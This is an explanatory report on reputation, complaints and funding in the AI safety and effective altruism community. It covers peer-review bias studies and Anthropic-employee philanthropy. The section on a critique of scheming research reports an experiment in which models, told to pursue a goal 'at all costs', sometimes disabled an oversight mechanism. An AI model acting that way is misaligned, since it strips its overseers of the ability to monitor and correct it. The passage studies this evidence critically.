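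Steve's former partner and the reluctant host described separate events. His reputation for pushiness might have come from other events or from the host's story. Assuming a likelihood ratio of 4 for each report, the probability that Steve had a serious problem would be 77% if his reputation came from other events and 46% if it came from the host's story.

Confidentiality can make it hard to tell whether two complaints describe the same event. If two people don't want even the rest of the team to learn identifying details, two staff members could hold accounts of the same event without realising it. After a review in 2023, the team began building a system to alert staff when different colleagues receive complaints about the same person. This should help them notice patterns, as long as they also check that the complaints are independent.

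How sure staff need to be depends on what they plan to do. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, H the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is true, and C the cost to the accused if it is false. On average, the restriction does more good than harm if p·H is greater than (1−p)·C, or:

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose that missing a conference does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person, and that keeping a harmful person away prevents 3 units. Staff should then ban someone if p, the probability that the person is harmful, is above 25%. If losing a grant does 6 units of harm to an innocent person and refusing it to a harmful person also prevents 3, the threshold is 67%. Two independent reports would therefore justify banning someone from the conference but not refusing them the grant, and three repetitions of one report would justify neither.

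The harm also depends on the job, since someone who runs a local group has more opportunity to mistreat newcomers than someone who writes papers at home. When Wise couldn't discuss the evidence with the accused, she sometimes recommended against giving them roles such as community organising, but usually not writing or research roles.

### From a complaint to a grant decision

In a May 2021 email, Wise wrote that people asked for her impressions of those they were considering funding. She added that if someone gave CEA staff their "unvarnished thoughts/complaints", it was hard to keep this separate from what funders heard. A commenter quoted the email under her 2022 account of the team's work.

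In an explanation quoted in the same discussion, Wise said she would keep specific facts confidential if asked. But if a funder wanted her opinion, she would probably say in general terms how excited she was about the person's fit for the work. She added that she couldn't remember ever having done this and should develop a clearer policy. She wasn't sure she had ever given such an opinion based on what people had told her about themselves, rather than on her own observations and other people's accounts.

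Confidentiality doesn't fully solve the problem, because a lukewarm opinion can damage an application as much as disclosing the facts would. One commenter said that almost everyone involved in a conflict looks at least a bit bad, and didn't feel safe confiding in someone who was also an evaluator. Someone with this worry might stay silent about a colleague's misconduct to protect their own next grant.

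Some members of the team also advised EA Funds, which included the Long-Term Future Fund. A reader of the team's 2023 update worried about a socially awkward applicant who had made someone uncomfortable at an event without realising it. The reader argued that the team mostly hears bad things about people, so grantmakers might get an unfairly negative picture of the applicant.

A manager at EA Funds said in another discussion that the community health team rarely commented on grants, but that its comments were almost always helpful. A typical comment was that a few people had felt uncomfortable around an applicant, so the applicant shouldn't do community building in person. Another participant, who recommended grants, wanted to hear such warnings and said they would feel terrible if they repeatedly funded people who turned out to be harmful.

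A third participant also welcomed warnings about misconduct, but claimed to know of at least three cases in which the team's influence had gone beyond this. The examples described staff recommending against funding any coordinator for a particular community, and an organiser who felt pressured not to ban a troublesome member and feared losing funding if they did. This is one person's account, and it gives too little detail to check.

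The team's advice can also help applicants, and it did in at least two of the three grantmaker cases from 2021. One involved the exaggerated rumour. The other involved someone who had publicly asked others to hold them accountable after a mental health episode that included significant lying. Wise talked to this person and their manager about what they would do if the problems returned, then told the grantmakers that her concerns were resolved. In the third case, the team advised a funder about a possible risk to its reputation, but the summary doesn't include the outcome.

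The Centre for Effective Altruism now says that if people privately tell its community health team something unflattering about themselves, and staff have no other source, staff won't use it against them by default. The exceptions include crimes and physical danger. In one invented example, Ben admits that he gave false information on a grant application. Staff talk to him but take no other action. If a coworker later reports it too, staff feel freer to act, for instance by not admitting him to conferences.

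The example specifies that Ben wasn't applying to the team's employer. This condition matters more since EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025, because the team and those funds now share an employer. Neither the FAQ nor the confidentiality policy explains when staff may advise a funder about an applicant. There seem to be no public figures on how often funders ask, or how often the answer changes a decision. A cautious applicant would therefore do well to ask what staff might pass on before telling them anything sensitive.

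### Bans and ordinary rejections

EA Global turns people away for many reasons unrelated to conduct. EA Global says it accepted 84% of applicants in 2024 and mainly considered their familiarity with EA and their potential to advance professionally in ways that would help EA's goals. It still pointed applicants to its published criteria in 2026. Solar (2026), promoting that year's London conference, said the bar was easier to meet than people often assumed.

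If 3,000 people applied in a year and EA Global accepted 84% of them, it would reject 480. The community health team's list for about 2021 has only two new bans from CEA events. Misconduct could account for more than two of the rejections, because older bans remain in force and the team may have become stricter. Even so, someone who knows only that EA Global rejected a researcher has almost no reason to suspect misconduct.

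The organisers have told applicants that a rejection isn't a signal to funders or employers, and that they share rejected applications only with people who need to know. But they usually don't give reasons, so applicants have to guess. A physician whom EA Global turned down three times in 2021 and 2022 described spending many hours on possible explanations, including that the organisers had marked the physician as a troublemaker for a post about feeling disillusioned with EA. The physician presented this as speculation, and nothing in the rejection emails supported it. CEA could prevent some of this worry by always telling people when the reason is their conduct, as it did with Steve, even if it can't give details.

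A CEA ban also has limited reach. Local organisers handle admissions for CEA's smaller regional conferences (EAGx), according to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, though the community health team advises on some of them. Shared offices such as LISA and Constellation decide for themselves whom to admit, and a frontier AI company can hire someone CEA has banned.

In 2023 the community health team considered doing more work in AI safety, partly because some people in the field had asked for it. A team member acknowledged that it would have fewer "levers" there, since it couldn't keep people out of events that CEA didn't run, but thought the field might be important enough to justify the work. One reader worried that a controversial decision would then damage the reputations of both EA and AI safety, and wanted the field to create its own coordinating body. The team's FAQ still describes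 its purpose as supporting the EA community. Outside CEA's events, people in AI safety therefore probably rely more on employers' complaint procedures and whisper networks.

### Failures by silence and by publicity

In early 2023, TIME magazine reported allegations of sexual misconduct in effective altruism, including one against an influential figure whom it didn't name. Owen Cotton-Barratt then identified himself as that person and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, part of the umbrella organisation that housed CEA. Zabel, Beckstead and other members of that board announced that an independent law firm would examine his behaviour and the community health team's response.

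Effective Ventures published its boards' conclusions in January 2024. The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women younger and less influential than him, and that this had upset several of them. They also found that in at least one case he had kept trying to contact someone who had asked him to stop. Cotton-Barratt said he deeply regretted his actions, which were wrong and harmful, and would accept the restrictions. He told the boards the finding about continued contact confused him.

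Before some of the later incidents, Wise had told Cotton-Barratt that his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards found no clear evidence that her friendship with him had unduly biased her, but criticised the lack of a procedure for handing the case to someone else. She told the full boards about his conduct only after the TIME article appeared, and her manager had only partial information. Confidentiality protected the women who spoke to her, but it also meant that few people could see a pattern or question her decisions. Wise apologised, and the team now puts more than one person on most cases.

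The boards banned Cotton-Barratt from Effective Ventures' activities for two years, until February 2025, and set conditions for his return, but allowed him to keep posting on the EA Forum. During the ban, staff had to flag any grant application he made to an Effective Ventures organisation so the boards could veto it. Catherine Low, another member of the community health team, invited people deciding whether to work with him to ask the team for input. The case is the clearest public example of a conduct complaint affecting access to events, grants and work at the same time.

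In September 2023 Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, published allegations by two former workers that Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects, had mistreated them. According to Pace, the two had expected the community to take no serious action and Nonlinear to retaliate quietly. Pace also wrote that some people had hoped the community health team would pursue justice for them.

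Chana Messinger, then a manager on the team, replied that pursuing justice was not its mission and that it was not "the EA police". She said the team rarely published its findings, partly because doing so took so much time, but used what it learned far more often than critics supposed. She added that staff sometimes couldn't correct a public account they knew was inaccurate, because they had promised confidentiality.

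Nonlinear disputed the allegations. It complained that Pace had refused to wait a week for its evidence, and in December it published a long rebuttal with messages and other documents. Pace's post warned people who might never have been warned privately, and it let Nonlinear answer specific claims in public. But many readers had formed an opinion before the full rebuttal appeared, and some would never read it.

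Effective Ventures showed Cotton-Barratt and the community health team a draft of its conclusions and made minor changes in response. That gave the people it criticised a chance to correct errors before publication, though they never saw the investigators' full report. The process was also slow, as the conclusions came out almost a year after Cotton-Barratt resigned and at least two years after Wise first received information about possible misconduct in 2021.

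## How early recognition compounds in small scientific fields

In a small field, an early success can affect someone's reputation for years, as can a complaint. A first grant makes the next one easier to get, and a well-known co-author brings a paper more readers. Sociologists and economists have studied this mostly in academic science, where funders keep records of who applied and who won.

### Invisible colleges and the Matthew effect

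In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived an old phrase, "invisible college", for informal groups of perhaps a hundred researchers who sent each other drafts, met at the same conferences and visited each other's laboratories. Members of such a group read, cite and review one another's work, and recommend one another. Price thought the groups formed because nobody could keep up with everything in a large field, so leading researchers followed each other's work instead.

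The sociologist Diana Crane tested the idea on two specialities, the spread of farming innovations and the mathematics of finite groups. Her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* describes a few very productive people who connected many smaller groups of collaborators. Researchers also got ideas from outside their speciality, so an invisible college needn't be closed. AI safety fitted Price's description well when most academics ignored it. It has since grown well beyond a hundred people and probably now contains several overlapping colleges.

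The Matthew effect is the tendency for people who are already recognized to get more credit than others for similar work. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, some of whom had noticed that they got most of the credit for papers they wrote with unknown colleagues. Merton thought this was unfair to the colleagues but partly useful to science, because a famous name helps busy readers find important results.

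### How luck compounds

Suppose Ruth and Ben are equally good researchers at the start of their careers. An urn holds one red ball for Ruth and one blue ball for Ben. We repeatedly draw a ball at random, put it back and add another of the same colour. Each draw represents an opportunity, such as a grant, and the extra ball represents the recognition that comes with it. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn.

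Ruth wins the first two draws with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because after her first win two of the three balls are red. Ben also has a 1/3 chance of winning both, which leaves 1/3 for one win each. The same thing happens with more draws. Any particular sequence of n draws in which Ruth wins k has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives:

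P(Ruth wins k of n) = 1/(n+1)

Every result from 0 wins to n wins is therefore equally likely, and in the long run Ruth's share of the balls is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Ruth and Ben each have a one in four chance of ending up with at least three-quarters of the balls, so half the time one of two equally good researchers gets at least three-quarters of the recognition. Whoever wins the first draw finishes ahead three times out of four.

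If a fair coin decided each of 100 opportunities, the chance that one of them would win at least 75 would be less than one in a million. In the urn model, that chance is about 51%.

Luck matters most to people with short track records. If Ruth and Ben each started with ten balls, the chance that one of them would end up with three-quarters or more would be only about 2%.

The urn leaves out ability and makes every decision depend on past recognition. If one decision in ten ignored recognition and gave both an equal chance, their shares would drift back towards equality, but the number of balls would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve an early gap. Real funders can also look at the work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better researchers should win more grants, but argues that feedback can exaggerate the differences between them. The urn shows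 that a large gap can arise without any difference in ability, but we can't use it to estimate how much of any real gap is luck.

### Applicants on either side of a funding line

The Matthew effect is hard to measure because people who win early may simply be better. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) addressed this by comparing near-identical applicants for a €250,000 early-career grant that the Dutch research council gives to some recent PhDs. The council funded everyone whose review score was above a cutoff, so for applicants very close to it, winning was almost a matter of luck.

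| What happened later | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, people who narrowly won a first grant had collected about €180,000 more, not counting that grant, than people who narrowly missed it. But they didn't have more publications or citations. The first grant itself may have impressed later reviewers, or the money may have given the winners time to write better proposals.

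Some of the gap between the near-missers' 10% and the narrow winners' 26% arose because unsuccessful applicants stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, about 25% of the near-missers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the winners who applied had succeeded at the near-missers' rate, about 15% of all the narrow winners would have won a second grant. By this rough calculation, applying more often explains about a third of the gap.

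The effect seems to be smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with data from six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of those funded and 18% of those not funded won funding later, a difference that could be chance. A model of all the applicants did find a Matthew effect, mostly because early winners applied again more often rather than because reviewers scored them higher. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that it counted only later applications to the same funder, so it would miss someone who gave up on one funder and succeeded with another.

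*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of medical researchers in Britain, found that an early grant led to more research income but no other overall difference in academic output. Women who won a grant, however, gained more citations and influence than women who didn't.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* discusses how early rejection might help people by teaching them useful lessons or making them work harder. Unfunded applicants who apply again do tend to have well-cited papers, but the six-funder study suggests that this is because applicants with well-cited papers are more likely to apply again.

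Discouragement probably matters in AI safety too. Young Dutch scientists relied mainly on one programme, much as a large new safety nonprofit relies on Coefficient Giving, so one rejection can look final to either. A good engineer, though, can still apply to the frontier AI companies.

Timaeus's early grants helped it raise more money, which looks like an example of the Matthew effect, but we can't tell from a single success what would have happened without the first grant. Someone with access to the Long-Term Future Fund's scores might be able to estimate the effect of a grant by comparing the later careers of applicants just above and just below the funding threshold.

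### What a tie to a reviewer is worth

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) is the best-known study of favouritism in peer review. Wennerås and Wold, two Swedish scientists, went to court to obtain the scores that the Swedish Medical Research Council had given to 114 applicants for 20 fellowships. They compared each applicant's score for scientific competence with their publications, counting a paper in a journal with an impact factor of 3 as three "impact points".

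Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher, on a 0-to-4 scale, than equally productive applicants without one. An applicant without a tie needed about 67 more impact points to make up the difference, and the average applicant had 40 in total. Women needed about 64 more than men to get the same score. The estimates are imprecise because only about 14 applicants had a tie, and the advantage of a tie could plausibly have been worth anywhere from 29 to 105 impact points.

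The committee member with the tie wasn't allowed to score the applicant, so the advantage came from the other members' scores. This is direct evidence that recusal doesn't remove a friend's influence, which was the earlier worry. When researchers later repeated the analysis on newer applications to Sweden's medical research council, women had a small advantage over men, but a tie to a reviewer still raised scores by about 15%.

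Wennerås and Wold called this nepotism, but the colleagues might have known something good about an applicant that a list of publications doesn't show. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) tried to separate the two explanations using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

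NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were connected to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent ones. She measured each application's quality by citations to papers based on the preliminary research behind it. Researchers usually published this work even if they didn't get the grant, so she could measure rejected applications too.

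Committees favoured applicants who were close to their permanent members. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, as much as a modest improvement in the application would have. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member knew the area, with the relationship between quality and funding over 50% stronger.

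In Li's model, a reviewer recommends a project close to their own work if they expect its quality to exceed U − B, where U is the value of the best alternative and B is the reviewer's bias. To see how the two effects compete, suppose the fair-minded grantmaker from the earlier example now lowers her bar for acquaintances by B. Her bar for strangers is still 70, and reliability is still 0.8 for acquaintances and 0.3 for strangers.

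| Whom she funds | Bar | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 70 | 74 |
| Acquaintances, no bias | 70 | 79 |
| Acquaintances, B = 5 | 65 | 75 |
| Acquaintances, B = 10 | 60 | 71 |

With a bias of 5, she still chooses slightly better among acquaintances than among strangers. But with a bias of 10, she would choose better if she had no extra information about her acquaintances and held them to the same standard as everyone else.

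Li found that the NIH gains slightly more from close reviewers' expertise than it loses from their bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. In the abstract of the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

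Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because they come from the same community as the reviewers. If a fashionable group cites its own work heavily, the group's taste could look like good judgement under Li's method. The comparison also leaves out people who never applied. Li told the American Economic Association that students might avoid a "clubby" field. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she suggested that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and applications.

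Grantmakers in AI safety often know applicants far better than an NIH reviewer knows someone they have cited. This might give them better information, but sharing a house or a social circle with applicants probably also makes them more biased. The NIH result supports letting people who know the subject judge proposals, but it provides little evidence about whether they should judge their friends' proposals.

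### What experts do when they can't see the name

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, which looks like the opposite of the favouritism Li found. They worked with an American medical school to run a real grant competition, in which 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150 without knowing who had written them. Scores for the closest and most distant proposals differed by up to 1.1 points on a 10-point scale.

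The most likely reason is that experts notice more faults. NIH reviewers presumably notice them too, but they also know the applicant's name and may benefit if their area gets more money. Together, the two studies suggest that knowing a subject doesn't by itself make reviewers generous, though knowing the applicant or having a stake in the area may.

The reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals, although a little novelty raised scores. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel ideas may have been weaker on average. But if reviewers do undervalue them, hiding applicants' names won't help, because these reviewers couldn't see the names. An unusual AI safety proposal could be rejected even by a grantmaker with no social ties in the field.

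### When a star leaves

Physicists like to paraphrase Max Planck as saying that science advances one funeral at a time. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

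After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6%. The new contributions came mainly from outsiders rather than the star's established rivals. These contributions drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

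Outsiders apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. But after a star died, fewer outsiders came in where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication, and there were signs of the same pattern in tightly knit subfields. So a respected person can deter others without blocking them, and that person's collaborators can prolong the effect.

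Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and AI safety is very different from biomedicine. It is young and has been growing so fast that newcomers can often start something of their own without displacing anybody. Outsiders may still hesitate to contradict a famous researcher whose friends make grants. Since leading AI safety researchers are more likely to join a company than to die, a closer test would be to see who enters a topic after its best-known researcher moves to a company and stops publishing.

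### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study current harms, such as discrimination, and ask who is responsible for them. AI safety researchers worry more about loss of control and catastrophe. The two groups share some interests, such as how a model reaches its decisions, but they don't often write papers together.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find the papers, then classified the authors by the keywords in their work. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50%.

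Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most scientific networks are held together by a few prolific authors, so this is only weak evidence that unusually few people connect the two fields. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

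Roytburg and Miller's data don't describe the social network around AI safety funders very well. They counted 9,634 authors who wrote only about safety, almost nine times the narrow estimate of the whole field's staff in 2025. Most of them are probably ordinary machine learning researchers who work on subjects like robustness. The conference data also leave out preprints, company reports and LessWrong posts, where much of the network's work appears. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both safety and ethics. The study is good evidence that academic safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, but a map of the smaller network would need to include forum posts and acknowledgements as well as papers.

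### Fashionable topics and company research

Reputation can also compound for a topic. If a respected group works on a topic, students choose it, funders see more good proposals about it, and its supporters become the next mentors. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

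Hendrycks may be right about where the interest came from, but that doesn't make the research bad. Students might also choose the subject because it is interesting and they can do some of it on small models. Large employers can start or reverse a fashion, and Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own work in the area in late 2025.

Employers also influence which results people hear about. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and describe only one company, but if they are accurate, a researcher there could build a public reputation more easily with positive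 findings about AI than with negative ones, even if colleagues valued both.

In academic science, researchers elsewhere can repeat an experiment, which partly limits how much early recognition compounds. In AI safety, they may not have access to the model. Conference review wouldn't give them that access, and much of the field's work appears without such review.

### The critique of scheming research

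A scheming AI system would covertly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises the evidence that existing models do this. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The ape research began with impressive stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every interaction, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

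Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions and attributing human thoughts to models. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to reach the original goal. The experiment shows that models can work against oversight when given such an instruction, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do without it.

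In a passage of their critique that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues also say that "a small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit community wrote most of the papers, and they warn of groupthink. Five papers that share authors and assumptions are weaker evidence than five independent ones, because the same mistake can affect them all.

In a new field, the few people who take a problem seriously will naturally write most of the papers about it. Li's study suggests that these people may be both better and more biased judges of the work. Overlapping authorship also doesn't show that a result is wrong. Other researchers can check an experiment by rerunning it with better controls, but they can't check a rumour that way.

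Summerfield and colleagues accept much of the case for studying scheming. They say there are good reasons to think it is possible in principle, because training can reward unintended behaviour and models learn from text full of human deception. They also acknowledge that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful, which fits with Marius Hobbhahn's complaint that conferences are slow. Hobbhahn's organisation ran the "at all costs" experiment. The critique discusses older models, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, so it can't establish what newer ones do.

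The critique came from a government institute that has close ties to the field and had hired Joseph Bloom after his AI safety grant, so people near the network can evidently publish sharp criticism of it. They may be better placed to do so than a grantee, since the government pays their salaries. After Terrace published his negative results, funders stopped supporting ape language research altogether. A researcher whose colleagues all depend on the same few funders would have good reason to consider that risk before publishing a result like his.

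## What happens when AI company employees become the donors

AI safety nonprofits could soon have thousands of possible new donors who all work for Anthropic. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and about half of its 5,300 employees take part in a programme for donating some of their shares to charity. Some of the nonprofits they might fund examine Anthropic's models.

### How shares become grants

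While Anthropic was private, its employees had few chances to sell their shares. In 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of staff who had been there for two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 current and former staff could sell up to $6 billion of shares in total, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. After the public offering that November, at $83 a share, anyone could trade the shares.

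An employee can also donate shares without selling them first, which usually avoids tax on the gain. Anthropic then adds its own shares. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company gives three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each from newer staff. If an early employee pledges 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the offer price, the total gift is therefore $332,000. Anthropic matches in Class N stock, which generally carries no votes according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026).

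Many donors put the shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that handles the paperwork. The donor gives up ownership and gets the tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants later, perhaps with help from an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so shares donated in 2027 might not reach a working nonprofit until 2040.

### Promised, available and granted

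The amounts depend on Anthropic's share price, so the table values each Anthropic share at $83. The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from a different company. The figures cover all charitable causes, not just AI safety.

| Source | Promised | Available | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Holds the shares, but has no payment timetable | None announced |
| Anthropic employees | $20B | Mostly from spring 2027 | No public total |
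| Anthropic's match | $46B | Follows employees' gifts | No public total |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112B | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | No public total |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1B for 2026 | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI | $130M announced by July |

The first three rows add up to $136 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* says Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December. At that price, the same shares would be worth nearly $200 billion. Their value could also fall well below $136 billion before most employees can give anything away.

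Anthropic's co-founders made the largest and least certain pledge in January 2026, when they announced that they would give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had just warned of wealth concentration "that will break society". Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and its value has since tripled only because the company's value rose. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders could legally change their minds.

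Anthropic has already put shares into the Public Benefit Fund, but it owns the fund and can decide how to use it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to groups such as workers who are worse off because of AI. It says the company does most of its mission work, including safety research, in-house. AI safety nonprofits may therefore get little from the fund.

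Anthropic has separately made some smaller gifts. It pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local organisations. Employees who sold shares in 2025 or early 2026 may already have given much more, but the total does not seem to be public.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake in OpenAI, worth roughly $220 billion in spring 2026, so it doesn't have to wait for employees to keep their promises. AI safety is only one of its interests, along with life sciences, AI's economic effects and support for communities. The earlier table of funders lists an estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026.

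The foundation is new, but some of its people already worked in the field. An OpenAI co-founder runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which covers model safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and its head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving. The foundation could still fund research that embarrasses OpenAI, but it would have less to give away if that research seriously hurt the company.

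### More donors with similar opinions

Thousands of donors can decide separately and still fund the same things. An essay on the EA Forum in spring 2026 explained how this might happen at Anthropic. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a priority, and some of them joined AI companies. The companies became valuable, which made those employees rich. The employees now plan to give to nonprofits that the same movement built, including some that check on AI companies.

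These donors share an employer, friends, sources of information and often advisers, and their stock is worth more if Anthropic succeeds. They may therefore be more likely to fund a nonprofit whose tests fit into Anthropic's safety policy than one that wants Anthropic to stop training new models, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

A reader added that the agreement begins with hiring, since people who think building frontier models is reckless are less likely to work for Anthropic. The company's match may strengthen this effect. If the only match rates are three-for-one and one-for-one, TechCrunch's estimates imply that longer-serving staff account for nearly four-fifths of the pledged and matched shares combined. They joined when the company was smaller and probably closer to the old AI safety circle.

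Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a stake in the company's success, because if the share price doubles, they can give twice as much to causes they care about. One employee who had pledged half of their equity acknowledged on LessWrong that this was "a source of bias", though they thought their own shares added very little to it.

Some established donors have a similar financial interest. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

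One objection is that people are entitled to fund work they believe in. The essay accepts that the donors are sincere, but argues that the problem begins when a nonprofit needs their money too much to publish a finding that threatens them. A drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs creates this problem even if the drugs are good. The essay describes the claim that nonprofits lose their independence when their donors have similar preferences as the weakest step in the argument. Whether that happens depends on how much of a nonprofit's budget comes from these donors and how easily it could replace them.

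Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as writing that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review Anthropic. The policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that received Anthropic shares would seem to have such an interest, at least until it sold them.

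### Three predictions

The essay's author said that if the worry was justified, three things should happen within five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares becomes the dominant source of funding for AI safety nonprofits, at more than about 40%.
- Organisations that recommend binding limits on frontier AI see their funding grow more slowly than average.
- METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

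The author would admit to being wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings also led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The first prediction can't be tested yet, because most employees can't give their shares away until spring. But it could easily come true. The funders in the earlier table expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If they gave that much every year, Anthropic's staff would reach 40% of the total by giving about $1.23 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the $66 billion in employees' pledges and the company's match, so the prediction could come true even if most of the money went to global health or animal welfare.

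There seems to be no public comparison of budgets that would test the second prediction. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. This is one side's account, and Muehlhauser's warning about guessing the reasons for a rejection applies here too.

METR may avoid the third outcome because it has found other donors. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, but METR now says it can't accept donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. If METR does fall behind other evaluators, this rule will be part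 of the reason, so slow growth wouldn't show that donors were avoiding it.

### How much the donors disagree

Political donations are the best public evidence of what Anthropic's employees want. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety regulation, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Anthropic (2026) has itself given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards. The employees' donations suggest that some of them agree with each other as well as with the company.

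Donors at different companies disagree more. A reader noted in a comment on Transformer that OpenAI's president and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that has opposed much of the regulation Anthropic's donors support. The pledge is about 125 times what Anthropic's staff had given to the four campaigns.

This rivalry could protect some critics. A nonprofit that loses support at Anthropic after criticising its safety tests might get money from OpenAI employees, whose shares don't depend on Anthropic's success. The rivalry would help much less if the nonprofit wanted every frontier AI company to stop.

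Some Anthropic employees may fund groups that want their employer to stop, but there seems to be no public record of such a grant. There is also no public list of the AI safety nonprofits that employees support. People can give anonymously through donor-advised funds, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about whether such grants exist.

Several donors can weaken one funder's veto even if they mostly agree. Suppose a nonprofit that criticises AI companies has a 30% chance of convincing any one large donor. If five donors decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is still 30%. If they all follow the adviser half the time and decide independently the other half, it is about 57%.

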